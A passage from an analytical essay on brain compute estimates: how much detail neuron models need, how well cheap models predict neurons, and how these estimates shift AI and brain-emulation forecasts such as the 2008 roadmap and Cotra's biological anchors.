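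Some factors already include others. The factor of 86 for Hodgkin-Huxley includes a time step ten times shorter, so multiplying it by another ten would imply a 0.01 ms step. If a program updates its synapses at every step, the synaptic compute doesn't depend on the firing rate, and a further factor for busier neurons would count the same work twice. A surrogate network's compute replaces the whole sum. The seven-layer network's 2e10 FLOP/s already covers the simulated cell's compartments, ion channels and NMDA synapses, so only features the simulated cell lacked, such as learning, need to be added.

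The size of a factor can also depend on the accuracy required. The 92-fold gap, for example, nearly closes at the 0.01 ms steps that Valadez-Godínez and colleagues preferred. Researchers have not agreed on how short the steps need to be. Carlsmith cites work by Hansel and colleagues (1998) in which integrate-and-fire networks needed steps as short as 0.001 ms to synchronise correctly. At that step, even an integrate-and-fire neuron would take 5e6 FLOP/s (author's calculation). Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1 ms steps, and his models can still recognise digits and predict sequences of them.

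### The same surrogate with five baselines

The multiplier for dendrites varies widely depending on the baseline. The table shows the compute for each surrogate divided by the compute for each of five baselines (author's calculations).

| Baseline | FLOP/s | Seven-layer network | Smallest Branch-ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events only | 1e3 | 2e7 | 2,700 |
| Izhikevich neuron | 1.3e4 | 1.5e6 | 210 |
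| Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron | 1.2e6 | 1.7e4 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 synapses updated every 1 ms | 1e7 | 2e3 | 0.27 |
| Detailed compartmental model of the cell | 2.6e10 | 0.8 | 1e-4 |

The same network, at 2e10 FLOP/s, can be used to claim that realistic neurons need either 20 million or 2,000 times as much compute as simple ones. The first figure comes from a baseline that counts synaptic events, and the second from one that updates synapses every millisecond. For the Branch-ELM, the choice of baseline even determines whether modelling dendrites raises or lowers the estimate.

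Applying a multiplier to the wrong baseline can greatly inflate a total. For example, a brain whose synapses update every millisecond has a baseline of 1e18 FLOP/s. Multiplying this by the 1.5e6 from the Izhikevich row gives 1.5e24 FLOP/s, which is 750 times the compute needed to run the seven-layer network for every neuron (author's calculation). Quoting FLOP/s per neuron without a multiplier is safer.

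### How well cheap models predict neurons

Arithmetic gives the compute each model needs, but not how accurate a model has to be. The best available evidence about the accuracy required is how well models that use little compute predict the behaviour of more detailed models or of real neurons.

In *Adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model as an effective description of neuronal activity*, Brette and Gerstner (2005) tested the two-variable AdEx model against a detailed model with ion channels. They set AdEx's parameters by injecting simple pulses and ramps of current into the detailed model, then gave both models the same randomly fluctuating synaptic input. AdEx predicted 96% of the detailed model's spikes to within 2 ms. This is strong evidence that two variables can replace a larger set of ion-channel equations, but it doesn't show that those equations accurately describe a real neuron.

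Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner (2014), in *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites*, tested a model on living cells. They placed one electrode on the cell body of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron in a slice of rat cortex, and another on its main dendrite, 600 to 700 µm away. Through these they injected fluctuating currents, mostly at both places at once. Their model has one compartment for the cell body and one for the dendrite, which can produce calcium spikes. They fitted it to the first 36 seconds of the recordings and tested it on the other 36, using this score:

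> Γ = (matches − chance matches) ÷ [average number of spikes × (1 − chance matches ÷ neuron's spikes)]

A match is a model spike within 4 ms of a real one, and the average is of the model's and the neuron's spike counts. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that fires at random scores about zero.

When Naud and colleagues repeated the same stimulus, the neuron's responses scored only 68% against each other. The model scored 50%, which they report as 72% after scaling for the neuron's reliability. A version with a passive dendrite scored 36%, or 53% after scaling. So the dendrite's own spikes clearly mattered, but one extra compartment captured much of their effect. The best earlier models of cells stimulated only at the cell body had reached 76%.

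Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, looked at firing rates instead of spike times. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency across the dendrites of a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell. A two-layer network with one nonlinear subunit for each of several dozen thin branches explained 94% of the variance in firing rate, against 82% for a single-layer network, so the subunits cut the unexplained variance by two-thirds.

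Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) used the most lifelike input, in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*. They gave a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 2/3 of the cortex more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, then adjusted the input until the voltage in the model's dendrites resembled recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. They then switched off the cell's spikes and tried to predict the voltage at the cell body. A model with 23 subunits in six layers explained 91.5% of the variance, and a single nonlinear function applied to the sum of the filtered inputs did almost as well.

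The next table shows the estimated compute each of these models needs (author's calculations). The estimates are based on the assumptions that a program replaces the filters in Naud and colleagues' model with a few variables that decay over time, that Poirazi and colleagues' model has 40 subunits, and that synapses of the same type share their time constants in Ujfalussy and colleagues' model.

| Cheap model | Tested on | Result | FLOP/s per neuron |
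|---|---|---|---|
| AdEx (Brette and Gerstner) | Detailed model | 96% of spikes within 2 ms | 3e5 |
| Two compartments (Naud and colleagues) | Living cells in slices | 72% after scaling | 6e5 |
| Two layers of subunits (Poirazi and colleagues) | Detailed model | 94% of variance in firing rate | 5e5 |
| One nonlinear function (Ujfalussy and colleagues) | Detailed model | Over 90% of variance in voltage | 7e4 |

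All four models need less compute than a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron, and three of them include some effect of dendrites. If this level of accuracy is enough, 1e17 FLOP/s would be sufficient to simulate every neuron in the brain.

The percentages measure different things, though, so they can't be ranked against each other. Explained variance in voltage is especially easy to score well on. According to Carlsmith's table of results, the seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the voltage variance in its own cell, barely more than Ujfalussy and colleagues' simplest nonlinear model explained in a different cell. Yet the network needs almost 300,000 times as much compute (author's calculation). Most of the variance comes from ordinary fluctuations, while spikes depend on the peaks. Ujfalussy and colleagues found that their extra subunits helped mainly with the largest peaks. Spike prediction separates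 models more clearly. Spieler and colleagues' integrate-and-fire model had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the surrogates.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these tests without changing the overall picture much. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) deals with the fact that many different combinations of ion-channel densities produce nearly the same firing. These combinations share the same strength of electrical feedback in the cell at a few timescales. This supports using simpler models where only firing matters, although a program that still solves the channel equations saves no compute.

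*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) describes surrogates for detailed models of three classes of human inhibitory neurons. The surrogates accurately predicted voltage and spike times at input current strengths that were not used in training. Small errors in spike shape sometimes led to larger errors in measured spike width. Because the input was an injected current, the test provides little evidence about how the cells combine thousands of synaptic inputs.

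Another result from 2026 points to a larger role for nonlinear effects. *A concise mathematical description of signal transformations* reports a formula for the electrical response of dendrites in slices of hippocampus. When fitted to all but one of the animals, the formula predicted the remaining animal's response with an average accuracy of 93.56%. The nonlinear terms outweighed the linear ones as the stimulation grew stronger, and leaving out the nonlinear terms made the predictions significantly worse. However, the electrodes recorded the combined signal of many cells, which can be much more regular than the voltage of a single cell.

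The number of compartments needed is still unclear. *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses* (2021) used a layer 2/3 cell with clusters of NMDA synapses. The reduced models predicted spikes and voltages significantly better as the number of compartments rose from zero to two per 100 µm of branch. For a neuron with 10 mm of dendrite, that density would mean 200 compartments, or 2.4e8 FLOP/s with Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each (author's calculation). This result is hard to reconcile with the success of a single nonlinear function in a similar cell, unless the arrangement of the inputs matters a lot.

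### Why the tests don't settle the question

Ujfalussy and colleagues showed that the effect of a modelling choice depends on the input the cell receives. They simulated two cells that differed only in the strength of their NMDA receptors. The cells responded very differently when up to 40 neighbouring synapses fired in a regular sequence, but almost identically to lifelike input across hundreds of synapses. Another pair differed only in whether the NMDA receptors became less responsive with repeated use. These cells showed no difference in their responses to the regular sequence, but their responses to lifelike input were only weakly correlated. A simple test may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model would perform in a working brain.

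The natural input is still unknown, and slices have little of an intact brain's background activity. The current that Naud and colleagues injected also probably didn't trigger the NMDA spikes that occur in the outermost branches, and their model has no equations for such spikes. Dendrites may be more active in living animals than these experiments suggest. Carlsmith cites recordings by Moore and colleagues (2017) in which dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

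Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith it was not obvious that the usual compartmental models capture everything a neuron does.

The retina is a partial exception, since experimenters can control its light input and record its output spikes. Markus Meister reported in a 2016 talk that a simple linear-nonlinear model's predictions had an 80% correlation with the response of retinal cells to a naturalistic film. The correlation between repeated responses of the real cells was about 85% to 90%. That is a good result on realistic input for a model that needs little compute, but the retina lacks some forms of dendritic computation found in the cortex.

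Even with perfect recordings, someone would have to decide which errors matter. Carlsmith describes a simulation in which Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike out of millions, and the network's activity was completely different within half a second. If the brain is similarly sensitive, no model could reproduce its exact sequence of spikes for long. Since brains work despite constant noise, their abilities presumably don't depend on that sequence. Bossard and colleagues make a similar point about populations of neurons, where a model can miss the individual spikes and still get the average activity and its variability right, while a very detailed model can get them wrong.

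Carlsmith guessed that firing rates are enough in many contexts, but not all. Sandberg and Bostrom were more cautious, because people recognise images too quickly for neurons to average many spikes, and the order of two spikes a few milliseconds apart can decide whether a synapse gets stronger or weaker. They thought it conservative to assume that an emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms. Updating a neuron every 0.4 ms takes 25 times as many steps as updating a firing rate every 10 ms (author's calculation).

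If the goal is only to match the brain's abilities, training may compensate for errors in the neuron model. This is less of an option for an emulation built from a scan, because changing the connections to correct for a poor neuron model would depart from the wiring the emulation is meant to copy.

### What experts think

Carlsmith found no consensus among experts on how detailed a neuron model needs to be. Anthony Zador thought integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, were adequate. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, thought such simple models were unlikely to be enough. He pointed out that no model yet captures even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system, although computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. Carlsmith did not conduct a survey, but his impression was that a substantial fraction of computational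 neuroscientists with a view on the matter, and maybe a majority, would consider a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron more than the brain's tasks require.

The models neuroscientists use in their own work are weaker evidence of what a brain needs than they seem. *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, from 2025, uses AdEx for neurons across the brain, partly because its few parameters have a clear biological meaning and it runs quickly in large networks. A researcher could choose AdEx for these reasons and still think it leaves out something a working brain needs. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that many common simplifications are habits with no solid scientific basis. Several experts admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, are partly based on gut feeling, their training, or the hope that their own research is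 tractable.

Participants at the 2007 workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap were informally polled on what level of detail an emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6, which range from spiking networks to cell chemistry. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that parts of the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and locations of protein complexes, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5.

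The consensus doesn't narrow the estimate much, because levels 4 to 6 run from 1e19 to 1e25 FLOP/s in the recalculated table. The roadmap names 13 participants besides its authors. If they all answered, the four dissenters were almost a third of them (author's calculation). Carlsmith also suspected strong selection effects. People who think emulation requires simulating every molecule have little reason to attend a workshop on how to do it, so the poll probably underrepresents them. The poll was also about emulating the brain rather than matching its abilities, so a participant could have chosen level 5 and still agreed with Carlsmith that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match those abilities.

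Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that experts were still divided over whether a faithful emulation has to model individual molecules. They consider this a strictly empirical question, but the field has no standard test for whether a model is faithful enough.

### One multiplier for many kinds of neuron

Nearly all the evidence about dendrites comes from pyramidal cells, which granule cells far outnumber. Ujfalussy and colleagues also tested a detailed model of a granule cell, and adding up its filtered inputs explained 95% of the variance in its voltage. A multiplier measured on a large pyramidal cell is therefore very unlikely to apply to a granule cell.

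Suppose that each of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex needs the seven-layer network, with a multiplier of 1.5e6 over an Izhikevich neuron, and that an Izhikevich neuron is enough for each of the other 70 billion. The average is then:

> (16 × 1.5e6 + 70 × 1) ÷ 86 ≈ 2.8e5

The average is less than a fifth of the multiplier for the pyramidal cell. If the smallest Branch-ELM is used for the cortex instead, the average falls from 210 to about 40. Cortical neurons also differ from one another. If only a tenth of them needed the seven-layer network and the rest needed the Branch-ELM, the average would be 2.8e4, and that tenth would account for more than 99% of the compute (author's calculations).

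A rare cell type can therefore matter more than a common one. In Howell's model of the cerebellum, the 16 Purkinje cells made up less than 0.01% of the neurons but had 23% of the compartments, assuming each granule cell had one compartment (author's calculation).

Averaging multipliers by the number of cells works in these examples because every neuron has the same Izhikevich baseline. It fails when the baseline varies between cell types, as it does if the baseline is synaptic events. If a cortical neuron takes 1e3 FLOP/s for its synapses and a granule cell with five synapses takes 0.5 FLOP/s, the multipliers are 2,700 for a cortical neuron modelled with the smallest Branch-ELM and 26,000 for a granule cell modelled with Izhikevich's equations. Weighted by the number of cells, they average about 22,000, but dividing the total compute of the detailed models by the total compute of the baselines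 gives about 2,750 (author's calculations). The granule cells raise the average because their baseline is close to zero, which makes their multiplier large, even though they account for only 2% of the detailed models' total compute.

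## What the multiplier does to forecast dates

A higher brain compute estimate delays the date when a given budget can buy enough hardware. If computing per dollar grows at a steady rate, the delay is:

> years added = orders of magnitude × years per tenfold gain in computing per dollar

Sandberg and Bostrom fitted trends to past prices and found that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. At those rates, switching from Izhikevich's model to Hodgkin-Huxley, which takes 92 times as much compute, delays the forecast date by about 13 years for commodity computers or 7 for supercomputers (author's calculation). A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so Sandberg and Bostrom put a mouse emulation 19 or 11 years before a human one.

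### The roadmap's dates

For each level of detail, the 2008 roadmap gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. Moving from a spiking network to electrophysiology raises the published total four orders of magnitude, from 1e18 to 1e22 FLOP/s. This delays the date from 2042 to 2068 on the commodity trend and from 2019 to 2033 on the supercomputer trend.

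With the corrected totals of 1e19 and 1e21, the gap is two orders of magnitude, so the delay falls to 13 or 7 years. The supercomputer dates contain a separate mistake. The roadmap's price formula starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that provided about 1e15 FLOP/s for roughly $100 million, so the dates it gives, 2019 and 2033, are for a budget of $100 million, not $1 million. For $1 million, the formula gives 2026 and 2041 (author's calculations).

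The next table applies the roadmap's two price formulas to a budget of $1 million, using the corrected FLOP/s totals (author's calculations).

| Brain model | FLOP/s | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 1e15 | 2023 | 2015 |
| Spiking network, synapses updated at each spike | 1.1e16 | 2030 | 2019 |
| Spiking network, synapses updated every 1 ms | 1e19 | 2049 | 2030 |
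| Neurons with 10,000 compartments | 1e21 | 2061 | 2037 |

Updating synapses every millisecond instead of at each spike delays the forecast date for the spiking network by 19 years on the commodity trend. Adding compartments delays it further, but by less than 19 years.

### The dates against 2026 prices

If an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, costs $25,000 in 2026, then $1 million buys 40 of them, which provide 2.7e15 FLOP/s of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The commodity formula comes close, predicting 2.3e15 FLOP/s for 2026. The supercomputer formula predicts 7.5e17, which is about 280 times too high (author's calculations).

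So the population model is affordable, roughly as the commodity trend predicted. The roadmap's 1e18 FLOP/s for a spiking network would still take about 15,000 H100s, or $370 million, seven years after the printed date of 2019. The 1e22 FLOP/s for electrophysiology would take $3.7 trillion. These prices leave out servers, networking and electricity. The spiking network also needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, which the roadmap projected $1 million would buy by 2019. Holding that much in the memory of H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, would take 100,000 H100s (author's calculations).

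The close match with the commodity trend is partly luck. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate in 2008 over whether consumer graphics processors already provided a billion FLOP/s for about $0.20. That would be 1,500 times as much per dollar as their commodity formula gives for that year, and a forecast starting from it would have put every commodity date about 20 years earlier. It would even be more 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than an H100 provides at $25,000 (author's calculations). H100 buyers pay largely for memory, fast links and matrix arithmetic, which a count of 32-bit operations leaves out.

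### Which FLOP/s a chip advertises

A chip has several FLOP/s ratings, and the highest apply to low-precision numbers. The table shows how many H100s at each rating would match the 1.2e17 FLOP/s of a brain of Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons (author's calculations from Nvidia's specifications).

| Type of arithmetic | FLOP/s per H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general purpose | 6.7e13 | 1,800 |
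| 16-bit, matrix multiplication | 1e15 | 120 |
| 8-bit, matrix multiplication | 2e15 | 60 |
| 8-bit, matrix multiplication, skipping half the weights | 4e15 | 30 |

The highest rating is 60 times the lowest, which corresponds to 11 years on the commodity trend. Comparing a brain estimate with the wrong rating can therefore cancel most of the delay in the forecast date from using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

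Only the first row is realistic for this model. The fast circuits multiply large blocks of numbers, while Hodgkin-Huxley equations need exponentials and separate updates for each neuron. Low precision can also stop the simulation from working. Near −65 mV, neighbouring values in the standard 16-bit format are 0.0625 mV apart, so a program that stores the voltage directly rounds away any change smaller than about 0.03 mV. With a 0.1 ms step, a voltage that should rise by 0.3 mV per millisecond would stay constant (author's calculation). Storing the difference from the resting voltage would help, and so would storing the voltage in 32 bits and only the synaptic weights in 8.

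The seven-layer surrogate is mostly matrix multiplications. It needs about 17,000 times as many FLOP/s as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, but only about 1,100 times as many H100s if it runs at the 16-bit rate (author's calculation).

Energy estimates have a similar problem. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg examined a claim by the physicist Lawrence Krauss that matching a brain with current computers would take 10 terawatts. That power implies 4e20 operations per second at 25 nanojoules per operation, an average for computers then in use, or 1e22 FLOP/s at one nanojoule per FLOP, typical of graphics processors. Sandberg warned that a processor operation may not correspond to a FLOP.

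### How Cotra's forecast used the brain estimate

The roadmap estimates when someone could afford to run a brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Training takes far more compute than running the finished model. For example, Carlsmith notes that one image classifier used about 1e10 FLOP per image but took 1e19 FLOP to train.

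Cotra's forecast uses Carlsmith's estimate to set the size of the model. Cotra took 1e15 FLOP/s as the central estimate for the brain and assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs might be less efficient. This gives 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second.

The main version of the forecast, which assumes a model much like existing neural networks, then calculates the training compute as:

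> training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples needed. H is the length of each example in subjective seconds, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Cotra considered values of H from one second to about 32 years and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

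The brain estimate enters this formula twice because Cotra also derived P from F, assuming about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per subjective second. Training compute is therefore proportional to F^(1+α). With α at its central value of 0.8, a tenfold increase in the neuron multiplier multiplies training compute by 10^1.8, or about 63 (author's calculation).

Cotra also considered other biological comparisons, or "anchors". The weights below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. The last column is the author's calculation.

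| Anchor | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, with short, medium or long examples | 65% | 63 times |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10 times |
| Lifetime: compute used by a brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10 times |
| Evolution: compute used by all ancestors with neurons | 10% | None |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode worm, so a higher estimate for the human brain affects it only if the same multiplier applies to worm neurons.

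To turn training compute into a date, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025. Under these assumptions, affordable training compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.55 years. A tenfold higher neuron multiplier delays the neural network anchors by about 4.6 years, or by up to 7.5 years once spending reaches Cotra's cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP and grows only with GDP (author's calculations). Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

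Misreading Carlsmith's range can also shift forecast dates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the range as 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s, with Cotra's value at the bottom, but 1e15 was Carlsmith's median. Replacing 1e15 with 1e18, the midpoint of the misread range, would delay Cotra's neural network anchors by about 14 years (author's calculation).

### Revisions and objections

In 2022, DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which changes the exponent α to 1. Jacob Hilton calculated, in a discussion titled *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (nostalgebraist, 2022), that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra's formula implied. He expected this to delay the forecast by a few years. With the new exponent, a tenfold neuron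 multiplier increases training compute by a factor of 100 instead of 63.

nostalgebraist pointed out an odd consequence. DeepMind's result allowed developers to reach the same performance with less compute, which should bring capable AI closer. Cotra's forecast moved the other way, because it waits for a model that takes about as much compute to run as a brain, however good smaller models become.

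The biggest error in Cotra's forecast was its growth rate for effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms and has nothing to do with neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the forecast implied 3.6-fold growth a year in this period, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than expected. A 2023 revision by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

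Faster growth also shortens the delay caused by a higher neuron multiplier. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold higher multiplier delays the neural network anchors by less than two years. A multiplier of a million delays them by about ten years, compared with 28 years at the growth rate derived from Epoch AI's summary, assuming the trends continue that long (author's calculations).

Other critics rejected the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, did not trust the anchors and expected new techniques to make the calculation irrelevant. nostalgebraist thought the forecast mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was still useful for setting rough limits. That defence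 suits brain estimates, which indicate how much compute would be enough rather than the minimum needed.

### What current AI systems need

Developers generally do not publish the sizes of leading models, so the compute needed to run them must be estimated. A simple network uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The table shows two published models and two assumed sizes for a 2026 model. Five tokens per second is close to human reading speed (author's calculations).

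| Model | Parameters used per token | FLOP/s at 5 tokens per second | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 7e10 | 7e11 | 1.4e13 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.75e11 | 1.8e12 | 3.5e13 |
| Assumed 2026 model | 1e12 | 1e13 | 2e14 |
| Larger assumed 2026 model | 1e13 | 1e14 | 2e15 |

These figures leave out the extra work of handling long texts. Even so, a copy running alone on 16 H100s could do at most 1.6e16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The compute used by one running copy of a leading model therefore probably falls within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and quite possibly in the lower half. A thousand copies would need a thousand times as much.

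By late 2026, leading AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas Carlsmith's example of human-level performance was a programming problem solved within an hour. The units in these models mostly add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function, with no ion channels or dendrites. This is strong evidence that many demanding tasks don't require detailed neuron models, though it doesn't cover tasks that people still do better.

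It also counts against the highest estimates for matching the brain's abilities. Sandberg made an early version of this argument in 2016, when a graphics processor with about 1e11 FLOP/s could already transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain needed 1e22, that processor would have had a hundred-billionth of the brain's capacity, which seemed far too little to do this. The argument is much stronger now. If matching a brain took 2e21 FLOP/s, a model running at 2e14 would be equivalent to about 10,000 human neurons, less than a tenth as many as a fruit fly has (author's calculation).

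A language model can write good code without resembling any person's brain, so we can't infer from its success whether an emulation can leave out dendrites. Emulation also depends on data that cheaper computing will not supply. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Mapping a neuron's connections cost about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping 86 billion human neurons would cost about $8.6 trillion (author's calculation), and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. An emulation could therefore arrive long after the hardware to run it.

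### What forecasters use instead

Forecasters can now extrapolate directly from AI systems. A later method from Epoch AI estimates the training compute for transformative AI using scaling laws, which don't rely on brain estimates. These laws describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its parameters and training data increase.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from how well AI systems write software. Its original model used "time horizons" measured by the research organisation METR, which rate the difficulty of the coding tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. It estimates how much effective compute is needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder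 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project's second-quarter update moved its forecasts only slightly earlier. The forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because their modelling and evidence had noticeably improved.
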